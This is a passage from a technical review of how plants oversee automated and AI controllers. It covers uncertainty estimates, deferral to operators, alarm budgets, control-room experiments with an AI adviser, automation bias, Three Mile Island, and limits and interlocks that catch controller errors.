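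Training can improve calibration. *UBMF* (2025) tested a filter that rejects uncertain cases on five bearing and gearbox tasks where the diagnostic model's accuracy had been below 70%. Accuracy on the remaining cases rose to between 80.5% and 83.7% with the filter's threshold at 0.8, and to between 87.7% and 93.7% at 0.9.

A new kind of fault is harder to handle. Most classifiers turn a score $o_c$ for each known fault into a probability with the softmax formula:

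$$p_c=\frac{e^{o_c}}{\sum_j e^{o_j}}$$

The probabilities of the known faults add up to one, so none is left for a fault that isn't on the list. If two known faults score 6 and 1, the first gets a probability of 99.3%, even when the readings come from neither. In a simple linear model, readings twice as far from normal in the same direction could score 12 and 2, which raises the probability to 99.995%. This kind of confidence depends on how the known faults score against each other, so it can be high even when the readings resemble nothing in the training data.

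Li, Atoui and Li (2025), in *Open-Set Fault Diagnosis in Multimode Processes via Fine-Grained Deep Feature Representation*, measured how often models mistake an unknown fault for a known condition on the Tennessee Eastman plant. They trained models on normal running and 12 faults, then added a fault the models had never seen. On average, six existing methods, including one based on the highest softmax probability, accepted more than half of the unknown-fault samples as a known condition. A new method accepted 1.28%, and wrongly rejected 1.12% of samples from known conditions. It measures a sample's distance to the nearest cluster of known cases, with separate clusters for each operating mode because an average across modes can be misleading.

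The softmax method's overall accuracy depended heavily on which fault was unknown. It was between 92% and 95% when the unknown fault was the loss of a feed, but as low as 57% for another fault. Li and colleagues tested the models in the same operating modes they had trained them on. On a real plant, a model might mistake an unfamiliar feedstock for an unknown fault.

### Telling harmless novelty from harmful novelty

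In *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation*, Zhang (2026) used disagreement between models as a warning. A reinforcement-learning controller ran a simulated local grid while several separately trained networks predicted the long-term results of each action. When the networks' predictions differed widely, a conventional optimiser took over.

Simpler novelty scores, including one based on Mahalanobis distance, were nearly as good as disagreement at recognising unfamiliar conditions. They had a 97% to 98% chance of ranking an unfamiliar case above a familiar one, compared with 97% to 99% for disagreement. But they were little use for predicting harm. Across unfamiliar episodes, their rank correlations with the loss of performance were between −0.22 and −0.16, compared with 0.61 for disagreement. An operator who relied on novelty alone would have spent much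 of the time on unfamiliar but harmless cases.

In Zhang's tests, catching most of the harm required handing control to an optimiser more often than a human operator could take over. With the threshold set to miss about 10% of the harmful states in a calibration set, the optimiser took over in 75.8% of episodes and removed 94.0% of the excess cost of breaking grid limits. With a 20% miss rate, it took over in 61.5% of episodes and removed 88.0% of that cost.

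### Prediction intervals and their guarantee

Conformal prediction gives a range instead of a single confidence figure. Engineers keep some cases out of the training data and calculate the size of the model's error on each. With 99 such cases, the 90% interval for a new prediction is that prediction plus or minus the 90th smallest error. On the reactor, the system could request a check whenever the interval for the predicted temperature extends past the alarm limit.

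*Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) gives the guarantee as

$$\Pr\left(y^*\in\hat C(x^*)\right)\ge 1-\alpha,$$

where $y^*$ is the true value, $\hat C(x^*)$ is the interval and $\alpha$ is the permitted failure rate. The guarantee holds even for a poor model, whose intervals will simply be wide. But the new case and the held-back cases must be exchangeable, which roughly means that they could have arrived in any order. The guarantee is also only an average. Intervals that cover 93% of ordinary cases and 33% of unusual ones still reach 90% overall if one case in twenty is unusual.

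For a diagnosis, the method gives a set of possible faults. *CVCM Track Circuits Pre-emptive Failure Diagnostics for Predictive Maintenance* (2025) applies this to railway equipment. A set with one fault is a confident diagnosis, but the maintenance crew still knows where to look if there are two.

When conditions change, a model's prediction intervals can miss the true value far more often than intended. *SteelAgent* (2026) predicted the tensile strength of steel with intervals meant to contain the true value in 90% of cases. When the test data came from a source absent from the training data, they did so in only 37.6%. The average interval width stayed between 357 and 412 megapascals across the tests, so an engineer would have seen little warning. In *Conformal Prediction with Stable Measurement Mechanisms* (2026), intervals based on low-cost air-quality sensors fell well short of their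 target coverage when the researchers moved from spring to autumn data, or from one year to the next.

Engineers can correct for a change in operating conditions by giving more weight to calibration cases that resemble the new conditions. This requires an estimate of how much more common each condition has become, and it assumes that the same inputs still lead to the same results, which is no longer true when deposits build up in a cooling jacket. Another response is to give no interval, as the method in *Decomposition-Based Modular Conformal Prediction for Two-Stage Modeling* (2025) sometimes does when conditions change quickly. With a 90% target, that method's coverage fell from 84% under a gradual change to 80% under a rapid one, while a standard conformal method's coverage fell from 73% to 69%.

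Comparing intervals with later measurements can reveal the failure. A 90% interval should miss about two of 20 results, but at *SteelAgent*'s worst coverage it would miss 12 or 13. An analyser that reports every five minutes takes 100 minutes to produce 20 results.

*Audited Selective Verification for Risk-Controlled N-1 Thermal Contingency Screening under Deployment Shift* (2026) describes a way to build such comparisons into the decision process. A fast screening tool predicts whether a grid can lose any one component without overloading the rest. The method audits some of these predictions with a full power-flow calculation and uses the results to limit the error rate however conditions change. The audits require extra computing, which is usually much easier to provide than an operator's attention.

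### Abstaining and deferring

In selective prediction, a model returns its answer $f(x)$ only if an uncertainty score $g(x,f)$ is at or below a threshold $\tau$, and otherwise abstains (*Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, 2025). Lowering $\tau$ usually makes the remaining answers more accurate but leaves more cases for someone else to decide.

A few simple rules can serve as the score. *Grid-Mind* (2026), a language-model agent that assesses new connections to a grid, is meant to request human review if the power-flow solver fails, an input is missing or a number in its answer has no traceable source. For an agent that searches past cases, the choice of cases may matter more than the threshold. *Archive coverage constrains abstaining retrieval for transient stability screening* (2026) found that the system was limited more by the range of cases in its archive than by its accuracy on the cases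 it answered.

Selective prediction doesn't ask whether the operator would do any better. Learning to defer does. Let $r(x)$ be 1 if the system refers a case to a person and 0 if it doesn't. The aim is to choose the rule $r$ that minimises

$$E\left[(1-r(x))\,\ell_A(x)+r(x)\,\bigl(\ell_H(x)+c\bigr)\right].$$

The best rule refers a case to the operator only when the expected loss from the automated decision exceeds the expected loss from the operator's decision by more than the loss caused by the interruption. If a model has a 30% chance of misjudging an obscure fault and the operator has a 40% chance, the decision should stay with the model, despite its high chance of error. If the model has a 5% chance and an operator who has just spoken to the maintenance crew has a 1% chance, a referral may be worthwhile.

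To learn such a rule, the system needs records of how operators decide, but operators' performance changes during a shift. Zhang, Rosewarne and Nguyen (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, point out that existing methods treat human performance as fixed. Their method accounts for the person's accumulated workload, because each referral can make the next human decision a little worse. It outperformed earlier methods on several datasets at every referral rate they tested.

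A plant could also use a second model to choose between answers. In *When LLMs Sit Above Diagnostic Tools*, Kim (2026) gave seven language models the data from 150 simulated Tennessee Eastman runs, along with a small specialist model's diagnosis.

| Who made the diagnosis | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Language models alone | 64.67% |
| Language models shown the specialist's answer | 77.43% |
| Specialist alone | 83.33% |
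| Perfect choice between the two separate answers | 92.76% |

The language models too often failed to correct their errors when the specialist tool was right. In 295 cases, the specialist was right and a language model alone was wrong, and the combined answer was still wrong in 140 of them. In the 99 cases where the language model alone was right and the specialist was wrong, the combined answer was wrong in only 15. Kim deliberately chose a specialist that made enough errors to study, so the size of the gap may not carry over to other tools. Still, adding a reviewer can make a diagnosis worse, so a plant should compare the combined system with its best single component before relying on it.

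### How many referrals an operator can handle

A controller that decides every 30 seconds makes 2,880 decisions a day. Referring 1% of them to operators means about 29 interruptions. If each check takes ten minutes, as in the earlier example, that adds up to nearly five hours of operator time a day.

Detectors often flag far more than 1% of cases. In *Evaluating deep learning models for fault diagnosis of a rotating machinery* (2024), the best of four models flagged 97.5% of cases outside its training data but also 10.3% of ordinary ones. At these rates, if 1% of the controller's decisions involved unfamiliar conditions, the operator would get about 320 flags a day, and fewer than one in ten would be justified.

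Guidance on alarm rates offers a rough comparison. The EEMUA 191 alarm guide reached its fourth edition in November 2024. According to PECM's *Avoiding the high risk of alarm floods*, the international standard IEC 62682 and the American standard ISA 18.2 are aligned with it. Their status differs in Britain, where HSE lists the European version of IEC 62682 as relevant good practice and EEMUA 191 only as a related document. The automation supplier Emerson gives these typical figures for one operator:

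| Measure | Target | Action needed |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms per day | Under 288 | Over 432 |
| Average alarms per ten minutes | 1 to 2 | Over 3 |
| Most alarms in any ten minutes | 10 or fewer | Over 10 |
| Share of time in alarm flood | Under 1% | Over 5% |

An alarm flood begins when alarms arrive faster than the operator can manage, for example, more than ten in ten minutes. Under the definition IChemE uses, the flood ends when the rate drops below five in ten minutes.

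The target of 288 alarms a day is one every five minutes, which would be far too many referrals if each takes ten minutes to check. Flags can also cluster. When the reactor enters an unfamiliar state, the system may flag every decision, producing 20 flags in ten minutes, twice the flood level. A single message that the controller is outside its familiar range would be better.

Operators can ignore alarms even when they arrive at a tolerable rate. HPOG, an oil and gas industry group, describes a 1998 explosion at an Australian gas plant that killed two people. Operators there routinely ignored alarms, which arrived at a rate of 300 to 400 a day, below Emerson's level for action, although one incident produced 8,500.

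### Alert budgets in grid control

The French grid operator RTE has organised contests for software agents that run simulated power grids. *Learning to run a power network with trust* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes an edition in which agents also had to warn a human operator when they were likely to fail. The simulated grid had 36 substations, and an opponent disconnected a line about once a day. Agents acted every five minutes, and the organisers tested them on 24 week-long scenarios.

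Each warning used up one unit of the operator's attention. With $\alpha_t$ as the remaining budget at step $t$, the rule was

$$\alpha_{t+1}=\begin{cases}\alpha_t-1 & \text{after a warning}\\ \min\left(3,\;\alpha_t+1.5/288\right) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

An agent could send three warnings in quick succession, but only about 1.5 a day over a longer period. A warning counted if it came between 10 and 60 minutes before a blackout, and 35 minutes was ideal. A warning that named the wrong part of the grid scored a third less. The agent gained 100 points for avoiding a blackout and lost 200 for a blackout without a valid warning.

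The two best agents each got through 16 of the 24 scenarios without a blackout. The winner gave a valid warning in five of its eight failures, and the runner-up in four. The winner sent fewer warnings, 0.63 a day compared with 0.78, because it first searched for a sequence of up to four actions that would relieve an overload. When an agent failed to give a valid warning, the warning usually came too late, often just after the loss of a major line. In two scenarios, both agents warned at about the right time but named the wrong area. The timing was partly luck, because they had no budget left for another warning.

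Marot and colleagues then tested simple warning rules on two other agents, a passive one that did nothing to the grid and an active one that used simulations to choose corrective actions. A rule that warned when one line was out and another was overloaded succeeded in 14 of 24 scenarios for the passive agent, but only 10 for the active one. Adding a simulation of possible line losses raised the figures to 21 and 13. The passive agent's failures were easier to predict because an uncorrected overload usually gets worse. A capable controller solves the easy problems, so its remaining failures come with less warning.

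The 2023 contest used a larger grid, with 118 substations, and asked agents to raise an alert if they might not cope with losing a line in the next hour. RTE's *Source code for grid2op.Reward.alertReward* gives the default points after an attack on a line:

| Outcome | Alert sent | No alert |
|---|---|---|
| Grid survives | −1 | +1 |
| Blackout | +2 | −10 |

If $q$ is the chance that an attack would cause a blackout, an alert is worthwhile when $2q-(1-q)>-10q+(1-q)$, or when $q$ is above 1/7 (about 14%). Unnecessary alerts lose points, so an agent needs a calibrated estimate of its own chance of failure to score well.

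Artelys' *Artificial agents designed to run a power network* (2024) reports that the company's agent, which won the power-grid contest, scored 61.13 for its alerts, compared with 48.97 and 46.55 for the next two agents. The runner-up ran the grid slightly better and used renewable power much better, but its weaker alerts left it less than one point behind overall.

No operators received these alerts, so the contests did not test how people would respond to them. Tools for real control rooms give the operator a larger role. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) describes GridOptions, which offers several plans for relieving an overloaded line and leaves full control with the operator. *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents* (2025) describes a similar arrangement, in which the dispatcher sees each recommendation with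 its predicted effect and the model's confidence, and can accept it, ask for an explanation or look for another action.

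## How well operators catch and correct wrong decisions

*Shadow operator* (Yang, Shao and colleagues, 2023) describes an accident at a gas company in Nanjing, China, in which a predictive controller went wrong and the operators noticed late, then recovered badly. The company distils air at between −170°C and −190°C to separate it into oxygen, nitrogen and argon, and supplies the oxygen to iron and steel works. The plant's output has to follow the demand for oxygen. A 5% change in load must be complete within 20 minutes and usually takes an operator 80 to 100 actions by hand. To reduce this work, the company uses the controller to change the load while operators supervise it.

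The controller relied heavily on an analyser that measured the argon content of the stream entering the first argon column. The analyser read about 2.6% below the true value. An instrument engineer calibrated it by hand during the episode, but it is unclear from the published account whether the calibration caused the error or revealed it. A controller working from a low reading tends to let the true value rise too high. High argon content in this stream is one cause of a nitrogen blockage, in which nitrogen collects in the argon columns and upsets the distillation.

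The operators could detect a developing blockage by watching the argon content at the top of the second column. An alarm sounds if the argon content falls below 97%, and the plant has to stop production if it falls below 92%. The operators on duty did not understand the controller's odd behaviour in the early stages and switched the controller off only when the 97% alarm sounded. That override was correct, but their manual control was slow and inefficient, and the argon content kept falling, to below 92%. The upset lasted six hours. The plant discharged a large amount of argon, and the oxygen was so far below its required purity that steel production suffered.

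The amount of harm the operators at Nanjing could still undo depended on their skill and the time left. Catching a faulty controller's error does little good if the operator who takes over can't steer the plant much better.

Late action seems to be more common than wrong action. Yang and colleagues cite an earlier breakdown of human errors in accidents, in which 40% were failures to act, 31% were delays, 24% were actions that made things worse and 5% were inefficient actions. The breakdown covers accidents in general, so it doesn't show how often the operators were supervising an automated decision.

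### How soon operators take over

After the accident, Yang and colleagues built a software instructor around a predictive controller and connected it to the plant's training simulator. The instructor can demonstrate a load change, share control of the valves with a trainee, give advice or take over. In its final mode, it is programmed to make mistakes by aiming for targets from a wrong process model, moving the valves at mismatched speeds, or acting on a biased measurement like the one at Nanjing.

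The researchers chose two novices with similar starting skills from a group of five. They randomly assigned one to a software instructor and the other to the plant's chief operator, who had averaged 97.6 points out of 100 in a skills competition. Over the last six of 27 examinations in manual control, the novice taught by the software averaged 91.7 points and the other 85.3. Only in a second experiment did the novices face deliberate controller mistakes. Both supervised the controller through three load changes, and when it went wrong at a set time in each, they had to take control and complete the change.

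The shortest takeover delay was 114 seconds. The controller makes a set of moves every 30 seconds, so it had time to make at least three more sets after the first wrong one. Yang and colleagues attribute the delay to the plant's slow dynamics, since a wrong move takes a while to affect the readings. The response times that safety engineers assume usually start later, at the alarm. The novice who had trained with the software took over sooner and scored higher in all three tasks, partly because the plant had deviated less by then.

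With only two people, the experiment can't separate the effect of the training from the difference between them. The faster one was also better at manual control. The controller was wrong in all three tasks, which is a more basic problem. A novice who simply took over one minute into every load change could have looked like an excellent supervisor, but would have cancelled many correct decisions on a working plant. The test gives a rough idea of takeover delay on a slow process, for people who already had an on-screen prompt to decide whether to trust the controller, but no estimate of how often they would override correct decisions.

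### Control-room experiments with an AI adviser

Researchers in the EU-funded Collaborative Intelligence for Safety-Critical Systems project ran a larger experiment on a simulated formaldehyde plant. *Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) describes the full design. The 92 volunteers had an average age of 25 and were mostly master's students in chemical engineering. The researchers divided them into four groups of 23. The first group had a basic control room without prioritised alarms. The second had prioritised alarms and paper procedures, the third had prioritised alarms and on-screen procedures, and the fourth had the same setup as the third plus an AI adviser.

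Each participant dealt with three faults, in sessions of 15 to 18 minutes.

| Scenario | Fault | What the operator had to do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Automatic pressure control fails on the methanol tank | Set the nitrogen flow by hand |
| 2 | The tank's main nitrogen supply fails | Switch to a slow-starting backup and reduce pump power meanwhile |
| 3 | Cooling fails in the heat-recovery section, with a flood of alarms | Keep the reactor from overheating until a colleague in the plant can repair the fault |

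The adviser used a probabilistic model built mainly from the plant's physical equations. It identified a fault when readings contradicted each other, for example when nitrogen flow was low although automatic control should have kept it high. It then predicted the next ten minutes in one-minute steps and recommended the action with the best expected result. For settings such as a flow, the model recommended a range and a reinforcement-learning agent supplied an exact value within it. In scenario 1, the range was 4 to 7 cubic metres an hour and the exact value was 5.6. The participant still had to make every change by hand, so the adviser corresponds to level 4 on the ten-level scale.

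*Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) and *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making* (Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) both compare 25 participants who had the adviser with 23 who had only prioritised alarms and on-screen procedures. Their findings agree but apparently come from the same trial, so neither paper replicates the other.

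With the two simpler faults, the adviser helped participants switch to manual control sooner, clear the pressure alarm sooner and set off fewer alarms. In scenario 3, Mietkiewicz and colleagues found no significant difference in performance.

The effect on workload was smaller than the papers' summaries suggest. On a standard questionnaire, the groups did not differ significantly in overall score, mental demand, time pressure or effort. Only frustration was significantly lower with the adviser. Heart rate was also somewhat lower, but the difference was borderline significant in one test and not significant in another.

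Mietkiewicz and colleagues measured participants' awareness of the situation in two ways. A questionnaire after each scenario showed no significant difference between the groups. On questions asked during the scenario, the group with the adviser scored significantly lower, especially on monitoring the plant and on intervening. Abbas and colleagues report increased awareness in their abstract, but their results show lower scores on both measures. Mietkiewicz and colleagues suggest that people who work through a full procedure take longer but understand the situation better.

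That loss of understanding would matter most when the adviser was wrong, but the experiment did not test whether participants would notice bad advice. Abbas and colleagues treated the agent's suggestions as ideal and measured participants' errors as the distance from those suggestions, so the results show only how well people follow good advice.

Eye-tracking showed that some participants looked almost only at the adviser's recommendations, some ignored them in favour of the written procedures, and others compared the two. Among six participants studied more closely, those more familiar with industry tended to prefer the procedures, and the one with the least industry experience relied on the adviser. One participant who followed the procedures and failed gave the adviser a higher trust score than another who used it and succeeded. Abbas and colleagues interpret this as regret at not having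 followed the advice. Six people are too few to establish a pattern, but a group average could hide such differences.

### When the machine acts faster than the person

In scenario 3, participants had to keep adjusting the reactor's cooling while alarms kept arriving. Those with the adviser strayed further from its suggested settings than they had in the simpler scenarios. They also took longer to act, opened more procedures and reported a higher workload. They had the advice throughout but could not apply it precisely enough.

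*Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, gives this scenario as a case where the agent could act faster than a person. It proposes letting the agent make the changes itself once the operator has confirmed them, and recommends including human delay in the agent's calculations. The published version suggests either fully automating such cases or handling them manually.

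Correct advice can be out of date by the time the operator enters it, as can settings from a slow language model. An agent could allow for a fixed delay, but an operator's delay varies. If a reactor is warming by two degrees a minute and the agent allows for a 45-second delay, an actual delay of 15 to 90 seconds could put its temperature estimate off by up to 1.5 degrees.

Much of this delay would remain if the operator had to confirm each small adjustment. The operator could instead approve the approach once, for instance by allowing the agent to vary the cooling temperature within set limits until the repair is complete. The experiment did not test that arrangement, and neither version of the paper shows that full automation would have saved more reactors.

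### Predicting whether an operator will respond correctly

Amazu and colleagues used the control system's records from 87 of the participants to build two statistical models of success and failure. The first, a Bayesian network, estimates how the probabilities of different events depend on each other. The second, a logistic regression, adds up weighted factors and converts the total into a probability. The two models gave conflicting results about the AI adviser's value in the alarm flood of scenario 3.

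| Support available | Chance of success, Bayesian network | Chance of success, logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| Basic control room | 22% | 31% |
| Prioritised alarms, paper procedures | 52% | 38% |
| Prioritised alarms, on-screen procedures | 36% | 43% |
| The same, with the AI adviser | 31% | 45% |

The adviser ranks third of four in the first model and first in the second. The form of the regression probably explains much of the difference. It has a single coefficient for the type of support, so going from the first group to the second must have the same effect on the odds as going from the third to the fourth, other things being equal. The Bayesian network doesn't have this restriction, but it has only 21 to 23 people in each row. The five-point gap between its last two figures is equivalent to about one person.

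In direct comparisons for scenario 3, participants with prioritised alarms made significantly fewer errors than those with the basic control room. Adding the adviser to on-screen procedures made no significant difference. Amazu and colleagues ran about 30 tests for each pair of groups, so one or two would probably look significant by chance. The benefit of prioritising alarms is plausible, but confirming it would require a repeat experiment with working operators.

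The Bayesian network classified 89.5% of runs correctly and identified 78% of the failures. Most of that accuracy was possible without the records of what operators did. Predicting success for every run would be right 72% of the time. Predicting failure for every run of scenario 3 and success for the rest would be right about 82% of the time, based on the network's estimates. The operator records therefore added only about seven percentage points.

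The number of alarms was the most informative factor, followed by the scenario. How quickly a participant made the first move did not help predict success in either model. Many of the measures, including the total number of alarms, cover the whole run, but to warn a struggling operator, a plant would have to predict success from the first few minutes, when fewer alarms had sounded.

Participants' own ratings of awareness and workload were strongly related to failure, but adding them to the regression did not improve its accuracy. Participants gave these ratings after the scenario, when many would have known how it had gone. Someone who had just let a reactor overheat may well have rated their awareness lower because of it.

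Abbas and colleagues tried a different model, which divides the stream of plant and operator data into hidden states. It identified failures in the alarm flood with 95.8% accuracy and often indicated them well before they happened. However, the researchers used participants' known results to identify which hidden state meant failure, so accuracy may be lower for new operators or unfamiliar faults.

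The results for scenario 2 can show how often advice may be wrong before it does more harm than good. The Bayesian network puts the success rate at 86% with on-screen procedures and 91% with the adviser added. Let $q$ be the share of cases in which the advice is wrong, and $s$ the operators' success rate in those cases. If the 91% applies whenever the advice is right, the adviser raises overall success only if

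$$0.91(1-q)+sq>0.86,\qquad\text{or}\qquad q<\frac{0.05}{0.91-s}.$$

If operators always follow wrong advice and fail, the adviser must be wrong in less than about 5.5% of cases to do more good than harm. If they recover half the time, the limit is about 12%. If they do as well after wrong advice as they would have done without the adviser, it is harmless at any error rate. These limits are only illustrative, because the difference between 86% and 91% is too small to be certain. Still, they show that the success rate after wrong advice can matter as much as the adviser's accuracy.

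### Automation bias and complacency

Psychologists describe two related reasons why people let wrong automated decisions stand. These are complacency, which is monitoring a machine too little because it usually works, and automation bias, which is relying on its output instead of looking for other evidence. Automation bias can lead people to follow a wrong recommendation or to miss a problem because no alarm has sounded. The operators at Nanjing, who acted only on the 97% alarm, may have made the latter mistake, although the accident record can't show what they were thinking.

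Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of automated decision aids*, tested 24 people on a simulated process plant, the life-support system of a spacecraft. A decision aid diagnosed faults and recommended repairs, and participants could check each diagnosis against the plant's readings before acting. The study recorded which readings participants looked at, and they generally checked fewer than they needed to verify the diagnosis. When the aid eventually gave a wrong diagnosis, the participants who followed it were those who had checked least.

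Half of the participants had seen the aid fail during training. They checked its later diagnoses more thoroughly than those who had only heard that it could fail, but still did not check them completely. This is better evidence for training with deliberate errors than the comparison of two novices at Nanjing.

Operators sometimes check the right readings and still follow wrong advice. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids*, ran two further experiments with a similar simulation and found three ways this advice came to be followed. Some people did not check every relevant reading. Others saw readings that contradicted the aid but dismissed them, and a third group looked at the contradictory readings without taking them in. A rule that operators must open the relevant display before approving an action would help only the first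 group.

On a real plant, errors may be too rare for operators to learn from experience how to catch them. A controller that sets a new target every hour makes 8,760 decisions a year. If one in 2,000 is wrong, it makes about four errors a year, and each of four crews sharing the shifts will see about one. This record gives operators good reason to trust the controller but almost no practice in recognising its mistakes.

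Distrust can lead operators to override correct decisions. Muir and Moray (1996), in *Trust in automation*, studied people running a simulated pasteurisation plant in which they could switch a pump between automatic and manual control. Any sign of incompetence in the automation reduced their trust, even if it had no effect on the plant's overall performance. People used automation they trusted and watched it less closely, but preferred manual control when they distrusted it. An operator who has seen a controller make an odd but harmless move may therefore be more likely to cancel its next correct one.

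*Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (Lee and Moray, 1994) reports similar experiments in which people tended to choose automatic control when they trusted it more than they trusted themselves, and manual control when they had more confidence in their own ability. Their trust and self-confidence may not match the actual error rates, so a mediocre operator who feels confident could cancel many good decisions, and a skilled operator who hesitates could let bad ones through.

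Time pressure affects how people use advice, but there is little evidence from industrial control. The closest case is the alarm flood in the formaldehyde experiment, where the advice was always meant to be good. Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, gave people logic puzzles with different kinds of AI help. Time pressure changed which kinds were most useful, and how people used the help depended strongly on whether they tended to accept wrong answers from the AI. A plant could measure that tendency in a simulator by including a few wrong recommendations among the right ones.

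### More automation and less practice

*Human performance consequences of stages and levels of automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) combined the results of 18 experiments that compared different degrees of automation. It counted automation as greater if it did more of a given task, or if it extended from gathering and analysing information to choosing and carrying out actions. With more automation, people performed better in routine operation and had a lower workload, but they were less aware of the situation and performed worse when the automation failed.

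The harm was most likely when automation went from analysing information to selecting an action. On the reactor, a display showing that the cooling valve is losing capacity only analyses information, while a recommendation to lower the temperature target by three degrees selects an action. The adviser in the formaldehyde experiment also recommended actions, and the people using it responded faster but had lower awareness, which is consistent with the meta-analysis.

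However, much of this research used students and simplified tasks. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, looked for the same trade-off among licensed operators in a realistic nuclear plant simulator and did not find it. Trained crews can rely on procedures, colleagues and years of plant knowledge. The trade-off is a good reason to test operators with failed automation, but student experiments are a poor guide to its size in experienced crews.

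Operators may also lose manual skill over months or years of supervising automation. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied process operators, argued this in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate the tasks they can and leave the operator to take over when something goes wrong. The operator then gets little practice in ordinary control but has to handle the most difficult situations by hand.

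Bainbridge wrote that an experienced operator moves a process smoothly to a new level with few adjustments, while an inexperienced one makes more adjustments and the process swings back and forth around the target. An expert who has spent years watching a controller may gradually come to perform like an inexperienced operator. The Nanjing crew's slow recovery fits this account, though there is no record of how well the same people controlled the plant before it had a controller.

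Laboratory experiments partly support the claim that operators lose manual skill when they rely on automation. In the first of two experiments by Manzey and colleagues, people who had used the most automated aid had more difficulty returning to manual control, while people who had used less automated aids did not. The experiment was far too short to measure a decline over years, but a plant can measure this directly by giving operators the same manual task in a simulator every few months and recording how long they take to settle the process.

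### Three Mile Island

A mistaken override contributed to the worst accident at a US commercial nuclear power station. Early on 28 March 1979, the pumps supplying water to the steam generators stopped at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Pressure in the reactor's cooling circuit rose, a relief valve opened, and the reactor shut down automatically within seconds. The valve should then have closed, but it stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours.

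About two minutes after the accident began, the falling pressure automatically triggered emergency pumps that injected roughly 1,000 gallons (3,800 litres) of water a minute. This was the right response to a leak. About two and a half minutes later, an operator stopped one pump and reduced the flow from the other to less than a tenth of that rate. The circuit kept losing water, the top of the reactor core became uncovered, and about half of the core eventually melted.

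The operators judged the amount of water in the circuit by the level in the pressuriser, a tank that controls the circuit's pressure with a cushion of steam. A rising level normally meant that the circuit was gaining water, but that morning the level rose while the circuit was losing water. As the pressure fell, water elsewhere in the circuit had begun to boil, and the steam was pushing water up into the pressuriser and out through the open valve at its top. No instrument showed the water level in the core. The operators' training had taught them not to let the pressuriser fill completely, because they would lose the steam cushion, so they concluded that the emergency pumps were adding too much water.

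Other indications seemed to support this. A light on the control panel had gone out because the control system had sent the signal to close the relief valve, but the operators took it to mean that the valve was closed. The pipe below the valve was hot, a sign of escaping steam, but the operators were used to high readings there because the valve had been leaking before the accident. More than 100 alarms sounded in the first few minutes, with nothing to distinguish the important ones.

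At Three Mile Island, the falling pressure was evidence of a leak, and the operators could have left the emergency cooling pumps running if they had given it more weight than the pressuriser level. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island concluded in *The Need for Change* (1979) that the accident would have been relatively insignificant if the emergency cooling had stayed on in its early stages. The commission also blamed inadequate training, confusing procedures and poor control-room design. The operators were not solely to blame, because they were applying a rule their training had stressed.

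The possible losses were also very unequal, since leaving unnecessary pumps running might have overfilled the pressuriser and damaged equipment, while stopping necessary ones could destroy the core. If the second loss was 100 times the first, reducing the flow was worthwhile only if the operators were more than 99% sure that the water was unnecessary. They had a plausible explanation for one reading, but another reading contradicted that explanation, so the evidence fell far short of that certainty. The operators at Three Mile Island could cut the flow within moments, though later designs can make such an override harder.

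Operators had already made the same mistake in September 1977 at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. A relief valve stuck open, the pressuriser level rose while the pressure fell, and the operators cut back the emergency water. The reactor was running at only 9% of full power, and the crew closed a backup valve after about 20 minutes, so there was no serious damage. An engineer at the company that had designed both reactors warned colleagues that operators needed clearer instructions about when to stop the pumps. The crew at Three Mile Island had not received any such instructions when a valve stuck open there 18 months later.

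## Limits, fallback controls and handover to manual operation

The operators at Three Mile Island had time to cancel a correct safety action. Some wrong automated decisions leave people no time to act, so plants need protection that works without an operator.

Suppose a reactor normally runs at 150°C, hotter than the one in the earlier examples, and must never exceed 180°C. A learned controller sets the target temperature, and an ordinary control loop adjusts the cooling valve to follow it.

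### Limits on values and rates of change

The simplest protection is a few lines of fixed logic between the learned controller and the loop. If the controller requests a target $v_k$ and the previous target was $u_{k-1}$, the loop receives

$$u_k=\min\bigl(u_{\max},\;u_{k-1}+\Delta,\;\max(u_{\min},\;u_{k-1}-\Delta,\;v_k)\bigr),$$

where $u_{\min}$ and $u_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest permitted targets and $\Delta$ is the largest permitted change per step. With limits of 145°C and 155°C and a maximum change of 0.1 degrees a minute, a mistaken request for 170°C raises the target to 155°C over 50 minutes. An operator who notices after 20 minutes will find it only two degrees too high.

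Engineers can set the rate limit to suit the operator response time. If an error of three degrees is harmless and operators need 20 minutes to respond, the target can safely move by up to 0.15 degrees a minute. This limit also slows correct responses. Because cooling a reactor is usually safer than heating it, engineers can let the target fall by up to one degree a minute but rise by only 0.1. The target still needs a lower limit, since a cold reactor can accumulate unreacted feed that later reacts all at once.

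Limits set separately for each variable can permit a dangerous combination. Maximum feed and minimum cooling may each be acceptable alone but not together, so the feed limit should fall as available cooling falls.

Limits reduce the loss from the worst error, and so reduce the need for human checks. Under the earlier expected-loss rule, a plant that can tighten its limits until the worst-case loss is a tenth as large can leave many more decisions unchecked. However, limits don't detect errors, so a target of 155°C passes them even when it is wrong.

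### Interlocks that fail separately

An interlock is fixed logic that blocks or forces an action under set conditions. On this reactor, one interlock might keep the feed valve shut unless the cooling pump is running, and another might stop the feed if the temperature gets too high. An interlock is much less useful if it depends on the same equipment as the controller.

Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, gives a formula for this in the context of software testing, and it applies equally well to a reactor. Let $b$ be the chance that the controller makes a dangerous move in a given situation, and $t$ the chance that the interlock misses it. Averaged over all situations, the chance that a dangerous move gets through is

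$$P=E[b]\,E[t]+\mathrm{Cov}(b,t).$$

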